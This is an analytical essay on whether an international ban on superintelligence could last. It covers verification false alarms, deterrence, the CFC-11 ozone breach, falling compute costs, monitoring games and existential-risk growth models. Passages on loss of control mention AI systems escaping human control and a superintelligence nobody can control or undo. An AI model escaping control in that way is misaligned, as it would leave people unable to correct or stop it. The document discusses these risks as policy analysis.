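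False alarms matter more when real violations are rare. Suppose a rival has a 1% chance of having a secret project in any year. Spies detect 90% of real projects, but they also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. About 85% of all alarms would then be false, and a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack an innocent rival. Suppose an inspection then checks each alarm, and it also catches 90% of real projects and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the spies, only about 23% of confirmed alarms would be false. But requiring both checks would miss 19% of real projects, up from 10% with spies alone.

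This is a strong reason to prefer the MIRI draft's slow start to quick sabotage, if there is time for it. MIRI doubts there would be enough time if the red line is fully automated AI research, because superintelligence might follow very soon after. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the gap at months to years. They also say the danger of misjudging a rival comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. That is partly true, but a government that has publicly promised to sabotage certain projects may find it harder to wait for better evidence.

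Some strategists want to make sabotage harder. Mazarr suggests that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while dispersing and protecting their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Such measures might well reduce the risk of war, but they would also protect a project that broke a ban. If governments make their projects very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable.

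MIRI would set the red line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Rivals could see a violation sooner and would have longer to respond. The draft treaty restricts the same things, so deterrence with this red line begins to resemble the treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja also think deterrence could lead to enforceable agreements. The remaining difference is whether states agree on inspections before they start threatening each other.

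### How the ozone treaty survived a large breach

Repair matters when deterrence and enforcement have both failed. One of the best-documented cases involves CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase it out, and nearly all production was supposed to end by 2010.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons, or 25%, even though countries were reporting almost no production. The measurements suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia. Two months later, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese companies had admitted using the gas.

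Matthew Rigby and colleagues located much of the source in 2019, using air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tons more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for 40% to 60% of the global increase. Other regions had too few monitoring stations to locate the rest.

Global emissions then fell. In 2021 Montzka and colleagues reported that they were about 52,000 tons in 2019, some 18,000 less than the year before and close to the average for 2008–2012. Most of these emissions are legal and come from old foam and equipment. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found that eastern China's annual emissions had dropped by about 10,000 tons since 2014–2017, to 5,000 tons in 2019. The region had emitted 7,200 tons a year before the illegal production began.

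Park and colleagues thought that the prompt reports and the response of Chinese industry and government might explain the fall. But emissions of two related chemicals had begun to decline a year or two earlier, which suggests that illegal production was already shrinking in 2017 and 2018, and that some factories may have stopped before the scandal became public. The breach was also not fully reversed, since new foam in eastern China may hold as much as 112,000 tons of additional CFC-11 that will leak out over the coming decades. Even so, the researchers expected no substantial delay in the recovery of the ozone layer.

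The breach lasted about six years, and for most of that time nobody outside knew about it. The treaty survived because six years of extra emissions do only limited harm to the ozone layer. The gas's drift across borders also helped, because it let scientists in South Korea measure a Chinese violation without China's permission. An illegal AI project would use a lot of electricity and give off heat, but it would emit no gas that revealed what its chips were computing.

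### A ban that lapses and returns

The survival formula counts a ban as finished the first time it fails. If states can restore it, a model with two conditions, in force and lapsed, describes it better. Suppose that a ban in force lapses at a rate of λ a year, and that states restore a lapsed ban at a rate of μ a year. Let A be the share of time that the ban is in force. In the long run there must be as many restorations as lapses, so

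λA = μ(1 − A), which gives A = μ/(λ + μ)

If the ban lapses on average once per hundred years in force, and states take five years to restore it, then λ is 0.01, μ is 0.2 and the ban is in force about 95% of the time. It has only a 37% chance of getting through the first century without a lapse, but for a ban on an ozone-destroying gas, the 95% figure would be more useful.

For superintelligence, what happens in the other 5% matters most. During a lapse, somebody may be trying to finish the forbidden system while states try to restore the ban. If builders finish at a rate of d a year and states restore the ban at a rate of μ, the chance that the builders finish first is d/(d + μ). If the finished system prevents any further repair, this is r, the chance that nobody can undo a failure.

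| Average time builders need | Lapses in which they finish first | Chance that nobody finishes within 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 20% | 83% |
| 5 years | 50% | 62% |
| 6 months | 91% | 40% |

All three rows use the same rates of lapse and restoration. In the top row, states reverse 80% of lapses, as in the earlier calculation. In the bottom row, they reverse only 9%, and the ban does little better than one that nobody can restore. The model slightly overstates the risk from short lapses because it lets builders finish at any moment, whereas a real project would need some minimum time. It also assumes that building time stays the same, although technical progress could shorten it while the ban is in force.

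This is the strongest argument for scrapping AI chips. Scher and colleagues allow a decade or more for rebuilding the industry, which would make a lapse more like the upper rows of the table than the bottom one.

### When nobody can undo the damage

Repair worked for CFC-11 because the damage built up slowly. A superintelligence that nobody can control would probably be an absorbing failure. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree with Scher and colleagues about treaties, but both groups think people could not reverse such a loss of control. In that case r is 1, and the ban has to rely entirely on deterring attempts and stopping them in time.

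Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps rather than in a single decisive moment, and to be far ahead of people in some fields well before others. New discoveries would still need testing, and factories would still take years to build. He does expect AI systems to escape control and cause harm, perhaps serious harm, but as a series of separate dangers that societies can prepare for. Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that one country would suddenly pull far ahead, partly because its rivals might steal the model. But they accept that people could lose control of advanced AI, so they offer less support for the view that a breach would be reversible.

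If Mazarr is right, the first illegal systems would do limited damage, and governments would have time to shut them down and restore the ban. But slow progress would also help a careful violator, because each step might be too small to justify sanctions, let alone an airstrike. MIRI and others call this tactic "salami slicing". Suppose states could reverse 80% of unstopped breaches but, because of salami slicing, stopped only 75% of attempts instead of 95%. The yearly risk would be 5% × 25% × 20% = 0.25%, the same as if they stopped 95% of attempts and reversed no breaches.

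A gradual breach might not be reversible. South Africa was able to dismantle its six nuclear bombs and let inspectors check its records. But a trained AI model is a set of files, and a government that shut down an illegal project could never be sure it had found every copy.

Gradual progress would also weaken the case for a ban, and Mazarr himself prefers mutual restraint and better defenses. With the original rates of attempts and enforcement, the ban has a 78% chance of lasting a century if nobody can undo a breach and a 95% chance if states can undo four in five. A supporter of the ban who is unsure whether Mazarr is right can average the two, which gives about 86% if both cases seem equally likely.

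## Technical progress that raises the risk while a ban is in force

The strongest reason to expect a ban's yearly risk of failure to rise is that the forbidden technology keeps getting cheaper to build. A project that only two governments could afford when the ban began might later be within reach of fifty companies, and eventually of one rich person. Cheaper projects are also easier to hide and quicker to finish, so inspectors would catch a smaller share of them in time. Both the chance of an attempt and the chance that nobody stops it would rise, and if each doubled, the yearly risk would quadruple.

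### From falling costs to a police state

Opponents of an indefinite AI pause made this argument in 2023, starting with the reward for cheating. AI that could replace human labor might make the country that built it richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments can't get rid of tax havens, which gain by taking revenue from everyone else, and the gain from breaking an AI ban would be far larger. Enforcing the ban everywhere would therefore take very strong global coordination, and probably a world government. Creating one might mean war with the countries that refused to join.

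Falling hardware costs have halved the price of computation roughly every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on advanced chips made computation eleven times as expensive, continued progress at that pace would return the price to its pre-ban level in seven to ten years.

Better algorithms lower the cost further, because they reach the same performance with fewer operations. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that in computer vision the number of operations needed halved about every nine months, though they were very uncertain about the figure. If that rate continued, and hardware prices halved every two and a half years, a project that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000 in ten years.

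The human brain, which weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, suggests that the cost of training a human-level AI could fall a long way. Based on Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the brain's computing power, about 10²⁴ operations should eventually be enough, and in 2023 that many operations cost around $1 million. The MIRI draft's ceiling is also 10²⁴ operations, so such a project could fit within a training run that the draft would allow with approval and monitoring. But evolution had shaped the brain for hundreds of millions of years before any individual started learning, and nobody knows when, or whether, engineers will match the brain's efficiency.

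Chip controls would not stop algorithms from improving, since much of that research needs only small experiments and a way to share the results. To stop that research, governments would have to watch researchers everywhere and suppress papers that now count as ordinary free speech. The opponents tentatively conclude that a ban could last more than a few decades only under a global police state, much as Nick Bostrom has suggested for cheap and dangerous technologies. They would accept a police state to prevent an AI catastrophe that was clearly imminent, but they don't think the evidence for one is strong enough. They also expect the damage from a police state to outlast the ban, as communist rule continued to affect East German voters after the Berlin Wall fell.

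The comparison with tax havens probably exaggerates the temptation to cheat. A tax haven costs its neighbors money, while a superintelligence that nobody can control might kill the people who built it and everyone else. A government that believed this would see little to gain from cheating and would have a strong reason to stop others. But the ban also has to restrain governments that don't believe it. The trends in cost are harder to dismiss, and some of the ban's strongest supporters accept them.

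### How fast the necessary cluster shrinks

If algorithms keep improving at the threefold yearly pace that Scher and colleagues cite, the computer cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks to a third of its size each year, or by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years. A project that needs 945,000 H100 chips today would then need only 16, which is the most the draft lets anyone keep outside a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor these computers and think it would be wrong to try.

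Newer estimates are mostly higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training operations F like this:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computing power improves capability, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Comparing models of different sizes that shared the same training recipe gave an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The operations needed for a fixed capability therefore fall each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

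That figure is uncertain because k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. Taken separately, the families give yearly factors of 4, 5 and 20, and the full range of uncertainty runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a still higher estimate, of 16- to 60-fold a year. It tracks the least computing power that any model has used to reach a given level of capability. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, drive the result, since almost any later model could match them with much less computing power. The high figures also measure progress in matching models that already exist, and violators of a ban on superintelligence would have no superintelligence to copy while the ban held.

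*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, measures the cost of running models, not of training them. According to a summary of it in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the cost of reaching a given test score falls by a factor of 13 a year. This would matter to a violator who already had a capable model and wanted to run thousands of copies as researchers. But part of the fall may be commercial. The price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

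The table shows what different rates of progress in training would mean for a project that needs 100,000 H100s today.

| Yearly fall in the computing power needed | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| 60 times (MIRI's high estimate) | 2 |
| 16 times (MIRI's low estimate) | 3 |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 5 |
| 3 times (the MIRI draft) | 8 |
| 1.12 times (a tenth of the draft's pace) | 80 |

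Some legal thresholds already have this problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ training operations to define a frontier model. But most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on an article by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever crossing the threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering it to 10²⁵.

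Progress can also speed up suddenly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed OpenAI's figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Since early 2026 the prediction error has been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 to 2025. General capability scores have not sped up as much, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this error doesn't measure what models learn later, through reinforcement learning. Still, a treaty whose drafters had assumed the 2025 pace would have been out of date within months.

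### Whether progress would continue under a ban

All these rates come from a period when companies were free to do the research and had strong incentives to. A ban would remove much of the funding, and the MIRI draft would also forbid the research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative, because better algorithms would keep raising capability if states limited only computing power.

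They think the research ban is enforceable because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would rely on intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research. This is far less intrusive than watching every citizen, and it is the best answer to the police-state objection. But it depends on the number of skilled people staying small and on the research still needing people.

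If AI systems could do most of the research themselves, counting qualified humans would no longer be much use. The draft lets existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues say that if anyone had already trained a model able to automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would be more intrusive. Every year of delay before a ban starts makes it more likely that such a model will already exist.

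Less investment could slow algorithmic progress even without a perfect research ban. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which spending on computing power contributes to better algorithms, so algorithmic progress would slow if that spending slowed. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A secret project would therefore need more computing power than its final training run uses.

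Small clusters may also benefit less from the improvements. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many algorithms help little or even do harm in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. In an invented example, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A violator with 16 chips would gain much less from such a technique than a large company would. Researchers who kept to the treaty's ceiling would also find it harder to discover techniques that work only above it.

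However, a ban on algorithm research might miss much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. For models trained with 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose 44-fold in total, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than the other estimates, but about two-thirds of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from data.

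 It would be hard to forbid, because people collect and filter text for many harmless purposes, including narrow AI tools.

A research ban would also have to prevent rare leaps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Steady progress would give inspectors plenty of warning that the treaty was becoming unstable, but a leap like this might give them hardly any.

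### Less time to catch a secret project

Even if algorithms stopped improving, computing power could keep building up during a ban. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this affects a pause in which two rival countries, one six months ahead of the other, both stop improving their AI. If the follower secretly starts again, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it. The time the leader has to do this is the response window.

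A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than the leader's six-month lead because the follower gets most of its early progress from the leader's ideas, and that help fades as it catches up. But in the model, computing power doubles every six months while both countries comply. A follower that starts cheating after one year therefore needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs only 5.7, even though neither country's AI has improved in the meantime.

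A shorter window makes cheating harder to deter. Suppose inspectors discover secret projects at a rate of m a month. The chance that they discover one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). In Gan's example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and the rival responds too late, and 1.0 if both race. A cheater caught in time also gets 1.0, because the rival restarts. Complying is at least as good as cheating when

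2.5 ≥ 1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw)

This requires mw, the monthly discovery rate multiplied by the window in months, to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, inspectors need a discovery rate of about 0.032 a month. They need twice that rate if the window is half as long.

Monitoring at a rate of m per month costs each country 27m, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. They will therefore fund a rate of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month, which deters cheating only if the window is at least 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

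| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

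Shared safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. None of these versions lasts as long as the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes for 2035 to 2040. But Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, and warns that the resulting date is "not an estimated treaty lifetime". The direction of the effect is more credible than the date. If computing power keeps growing and nothing else changes, the window shrinks toward zero.

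Gan's test also covers only whether cheating is worth the gamble. At the lowest rate of monitoring that deters cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of overtaking before anyone found out. Catching 95% of secret projects within the first 12-month window would cost each country about 6.7 units of payoff, more than four times what it gains from cooperating. Governments that feared extinction more than these payoffs reflect would be willing to spend more on monitoring, and they would need to spend more to prevent a failure that nobody can undo.

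### More parties able to break the ban

Cheaper technology also increases the number of parties that might use it. Sotos (2018), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, studies a world in which E people or groups each have the same small yearly chance P of ending civilization. If they act independently, civilization has a 50% chance of ending within about 0.7/(E × P) years.

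Sotos puts E, the number of people able to end civilization, at about two for nuclear weapons: the leaders of the United States and Russia. In biotechnology, about 180,000 people published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them could end civilization, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to be below about one in 26 million for civilization to have at least even odds of lasting a century.

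Growth in the number of people makes this worse. If E grows continuously at a rate r, the risk that would have built up over Y years builds up in only

ln(1 + rY)/r

years. A median of 600 years therefore falls to about 190 if the number of people grows by 1% a year, and to about 130 at 2%. Sotos warns that the formula becomes nonsensical over long periods, because it lets E grow without limit. It also leaves out enforcement. For an AI ban, P would have to be the chance that a party both tries to build the technology and succeeds.

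### What a rising risk does to survival

The same mathematics applies to a ban whose yearly risk rises for any reason. If the risk starts at h₀ and grows continuously at a rate g, the cumulative risk after t years is

h₀ × (e^(gt) − 1)/g

Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% a year and grows at 5% a year. The cumulative risk is 0.22 after 50 years and 2.95 after 100, so the ban has an 80% chance of lasting 50 years but only a 5% chance of lasting 100. The table gives illustrative results for other growth rates, all starting from 0.1%.

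| Growth in the yearly risk | Lasts 50 years | Lasts 100 years | Even odds of having failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | 693 years |
| 1% a year | 94% | 84% | 207 years |
| 2% a year | 92% | 73% | 135 years |
| 5% a year | 80% | 5% | 71 years |
| 10% a year | 23% | practically 0 | 43 years |
| 5% a year for 25 years, then none | 87% | 73% | 209 years |
| 5% a year for 50 years, then none | 80% | 43% | 89 years |

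Lowering the initial risk extends a ban's life surprisingly little if the risk keeps growing. Under a constant risk, cutting the yearly rate to a tenth makes a ban last ten times as long. If the risk grows at 5% a year, cutting the starting rate from 0.1% to 0.01% extends the time until the ban has a 50% chance of having failed from 71 years to only 117. A ban that looks extremely safe in its first decade could still be unlikely to last two centuries.

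It's hard to predict how fast the yearly risk will grow, because a threefold fall in cost doesn't make failure three times as likely. If the risk doubled whenever the cost of breaking the ban fell tenfold, and costs fell threefold a year, the risk would double about every two years. A ban that started with a yearly risk of 0.1% would then reach even odds of failure after 16 years. If the research ban slowed the fall in costs to a tenth of that pace, reaching even odds would take 96 years. The case for a long ban therefore depends heavily on the research ban.

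### What could make the risk level off

A limit on chip production would stop the buildup of computing power that raises the risk in Gan's model. The MIRI draft tracks new chips but lets factories keep making them. Making chips more expensive would help only temporarily if the technology kept improving, so a lasting limit would have to cover research on better chips too. Limiting chips would also have a serious drawback, since people use the same chips to run the AI systems that the ban allows.

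A research ban could stop the yearly risk from rising if it halted nearly all progress in algorithms and data. Slowing progress would only delay the rise, although an 80-year delay would be very valuable. If breaking the ban came to require less skill and cheaper hardware, governments would also have to watch more people to get the same protection, and the police-state objection would become stronger again.

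Monitoring could also get cheaper, perhaps with narrow AI tools that search power, shipping and purchasing records for hidden clusters. But a single improvement would not be enough if computing power kept growing. In Gan's model, the response window eventually halves about every year during a long pause, so the cost of monitoring would have to fall at the same rate to keep up.

The number of parties able to break the ban can't grow forever either. Once every government can break it, the number can grow only through companies and individuals, which it still might. The sooner any such limit takes effect, the more it protects the ban. In the table, a ban whose risk levels off after 25 years has a 73% chance of lasting a century, compared with 43% if the risk keeps rising for 50 years.

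## Whether a ban can lead to lasting safety

A ban will eventually fail if its yearly risk of failure levels off above zero. It could still have served its purpose if humanity had by then reached existential security, Ord's term for a state in which the risk of permanent catastrophe from any source stays low.

One way to reach lasting safety is for the risk of catastrophe to keep falling indefinitely. In Ord's example, the risk starts at 1% per century and falls by a tenth each century, which gives humanity a 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

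A constant risk could also be good enough if it were so low that something else would probably end humanity first. If people stay on Earth for another billion years, a constant risk of one in 100 billion a year would add up to about 1%. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, or about 0.18% a year, so the yearly risk would have to fall by a factor of about 180 million.

The hope that the present danger is temporary is older than Ord's term. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined that on many worlds, intelligent beings invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them. Some perish, and others pass safely through what he called the "time of perils". *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* quotes his passage, in which the survivors "place limits on what may and what must not be done", so Sagan saw prohibitions as part of how they survive. The philosopher Derek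 Parfit thought that people now live at the "hinge of history", a period that could decide humanity's whole future.

### Avoiding a transition and prolonging a state

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from remaining in a dangerous condition, so it grows with the time spent there. Every year that countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from moving to a new condition, for example by building a new kind of machine, and waiting longer doesn't by itself increase this risk. Living with a state risk of 0.1% a year for 105 years is about as dangerous as one transition with a 10% chance of disaster.

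A ban on superintelligence avoids a transition and prolongs a state. While the ban is in force, the yearly risk of a permanent catastrophe is roughly

s + h × d

The total yearly risk of a permanent catastrophe is s + hd, where s is the state risk from everything else, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, h is the ban's hazard rate, and d is the chance that a failure of the ban leads to a permanent catastrophe. If s is 0.1%, h is 1% and d is 20%, the total is 0.3% a year. Perfect enforcement would lower it to 0.1%, but at that rate humanity would still have even odds of lasting another 693 years. A ban can't provide lasting safety unless the other risks fall too.

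Some people think those other risks make a permanent halt hopeless. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* collects several such statements to argue against them. Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, has said that people must either make artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well or wait for an asteroid to hit. As an argument about asteroids, this is weak. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that all natural causes together have less than a one in 870,000 chance of ending humanity in a given year. At that rate, waiting a thousand years would carry a risk of little more than 0.1%.

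The blogger Scott Alexander's worry is harder to dismiss because it concerns risks that people create. He thinks that without advanced AI there is at least a 50% chance that within a century people will be dead or "careening towards Venezuela". Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% a year, though a decline like Venezuela's need not be permanent. *Muddling along* replies that regulation of nuclear power probably slowed American growth for 45 years without causing a catastrophe. This is some reassurance, but the regulation stopped the growth of only one industry, and 45 years without a catastrophe can rule out only yearly risks above about 6%.

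### Why standing still might be fatal

Trammell and Aschenbrenner turned the worry about waiting into a mathematical argument. In their simplest model, the yearly risk δ depends only on A, the world's level of technology. The cumulative risk can then be a sum over levels of technology instead of over years:

cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A) × (1/speed of progress at A) dA

The cumulative risk from each level of technology is its yearly risk multiplied by the number of years the world spends there. If progress doubles in speed, the world spends half as long at every level, so the total risk halves. If progress stops for good, the world stays at one level forever, and because the yearly risk there is above zero, catastrophe is eventually certain.

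Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine an event that sends the world back to 1924. The yearly risk may well have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. They think that if the century were repeated enough times, it would presumably end in catastrophe at least once.

Suppose, for illustration, that technology has to pass through three stages of 50 years each, with yearly risks of 0.1%, 0.4% and 0.1%, and that the world is completely safe afterward. The table gives the chance of avoiding catastrophe on different paths.

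| Path | 100 years | 300 years | 1,000 years | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 78% | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Twice the speed | 86% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Progress stops in the first stage | 90% | 74% | 37% | 0 |
| Normal speed, but the middle stage has a risk of 5% a year | 8% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Stopping is safer than normal progress for the first 300 years, though it has the worst odds in the long run. If the middle stage is as dangerous as in the last row, stopping remains safer for about 2,600 years. A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises this objection about AGI, arguing that stagnation might be better if the coming peak of risk is high enough. The objection doesn't refute the theorem, because a 7% chance of surviving forever is more than none, but someone who cares mainly about the next thousand years would choose to stop.

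The simple model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to become safe at all. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a society that can pay for safety:

consumption = A × x

δ = constant × A^α × x^β

Here x is the share of possible consumption that people keep for themselves. They give up the rest for safety, by spending on things like pandemic detection or by banning profitable but risky processes. The exponent α measures how strongly technology raises the risk, and β measures how strongly restraint lowers it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger than α. Under that assumption, a society that held its consumption steady and put all its gains into safety could reduce its risk every year.

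Whether society chooses to reduce the risk fast enough depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is above 1, people eventually gain so little from consuming more that they make large sacrifices to protect what they have. The risk rises at first, while people are poor and accept dangerous technologies, and later falls exponentially. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution rises as countries industrialize and falls once they are rich. If γ is exactly 1, the risk falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, which is too slow. If γ is below 1, the risk settles at a level above zero.

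With a γ of 1.5 and a yearly risk today of 0.1%, the simulation gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving forever. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that by only about 0.7 percentage points. Under the model's formulas, the risk eventually falls by about 0.4% a year. But possible consumption grows by 2% a year in the long run and actual consumption by only 0.8%, so the share that people give up for safety approaches 100%.

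### Stopping one technology or stopping them all

Aschenbrenner wrote in *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* that stagnation is risky and growth leads to safety. Some readers have taken this as an argument against any pause. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary for business executives, says the point about stagnation is enough to dismantle much of the case for pausing technology.

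The model doesn't support that conclusion for a ban on one technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that their result applies only when everything that affects the risk speeds up or slows down together. In their counterexample, the yearly risk is A × x, where x is an index of danger that falls as 1/(1 + t)² because safety policies keep improving at a rate that doesn't depend on A. The cumulative risk is finite and survival is possible if A grows as (1 + t)^0.5, but speeding up A alone, so that it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, makes the cumulative risk infinite and catastrophe certain.

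The example can also be read as an argument for a ban, because slowing the dangerous technology while everything else continues turns certain catastrophe into possible survival. Under the MIRI draft, people could keep developing vaccines, pathogen detectors and narrow AI tools for medicine, and governments could keep improving how they manage crises between nuclear powers. All of that would reduce s, the risk from everything other than AI.

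A ban could still slow general progress, since general AI would probably speed up research on nearly everything, including safety. In the simulation with a γ of 1.5, if all technology grew at 1% a year from now on instead of 2%, humanity would face at least twice as much risk at each level of technology. Its chance of surviving forever would fall from 65% to at most 42%. That is a serious loss, but survival would still be possible, and a supporter of the ban would compare the loss with the chance that superintelligence ends in disaster, which the simulation doesn't represent separately. Growth doesn't have to remain exponential. With the same parameters, survival is possible as long as technology grows faster than t⁵, so linear growth would be too slow.

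The case for speed is also weaker if developing a technology creates the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that complete stagnation is then the safest path, because people never run further experiments. Slowing down without stopping might make no difference, since people would run the same experiments later.

In a revised draft of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) look for the growth rate with the lowest total risk. They find that it is typically above zero and may easily be high. In a passage that 2PM reproduces, they add that this rate can be finite if running many experiments at once is disproportionately dangerous, but that it stays above zero as long as there is any state risk. These findings don't rule out zero growth in one especially dangerous field.

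*Safe Stasis Fallacy* raises the more practical problem that society keeps changing even when a technology is frozen. Opponents of nuclear power didn't intend to promote coal, but demand for electricity kept growing and people burned more coal to meet it. After a ban on superintelligence, some of the money and talent might move into biotechnology, where cheaper methods could put dangerous pathogens within more people's reach. The ban would then reduce the risk from superintelligence but increase the risk from pathogens. Continued change also offers some hope, because society can keep improving its defenses.

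### The missing argument for a fall in risk

Everything so far depends on the other risks falling, and the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that they will. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, he notes that people think risk is high now because new technologies have given humanity unprecedented power to destroy itself. Future technologies will be even more powerful, so anyone who accepts that reason should expect the risk to rise, unless they can explain why people will soon get much better at managing it.

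Thorstad also shows that risk has to fall soon and by a large amount. In his main example, the risk of extinction is 20% per century during the dangerous period. The table gives the chance of surviving that period at this level of risk and at two lower levels.

| Length of the dangerous period | 20% per century | 10% per century | 5% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 64% | 81% | 90% |
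| 5 centuries | 33% | 59% | 77% |
| 10 centuries | 11% | 35% | 60% |
| 20 centuries | 1% | 12% | 36% |

A ban that halved the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10% per century, but stretched the dangerous period from two centuries to ten, would reduce the chance of reaching safety from 64% to 35%. Ord's estimates are more favorable to a ban. He puts the total risk of catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, and the risk from AI at about one in ten. Removing the AI risk would leave about 7.4%. If a perfect ban did this, and the risks otherwise stayed the same from century to century, humanity could spend nearly five centuries in danger and still have the same chance of reaching safety as it would in two centuries without the ban.

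The value of surviving the dangerous period also depends on how long humanity lasts afterward. Thorstad compares two futures that follow a dangerous period of two centuries, one with a later risk of 1% per century and the other with 0.01%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.6 centuries of human life at present levels in the first future and about 160 in the second. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same cut is worth only about three centuries, even in the safer future.

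Thorstad finds the usual explanations for such a fall in risk inadequate. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and Ord suggests that humanity might acquire virtues such as unity and patience. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people. Uniting the world would therefore give each of them at most 20 times as many people to protect, but the hoped-for drop in risk is much larger than that. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids, but Ord estimates all natural risks combined at only one in 10,000 over the next century, and an engineered pandemic might well spread to Mars.

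Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best of these explanations. He objected that an earlier version of the model treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas the feared dangers come from technology itself. In their 2024 draft, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make risk rise directly with technology, which they believe answers this objection. The draft doesn't answer his other main objection, that real governments don't choose the best policy. Safety benefits everyone, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure could reverse their result.

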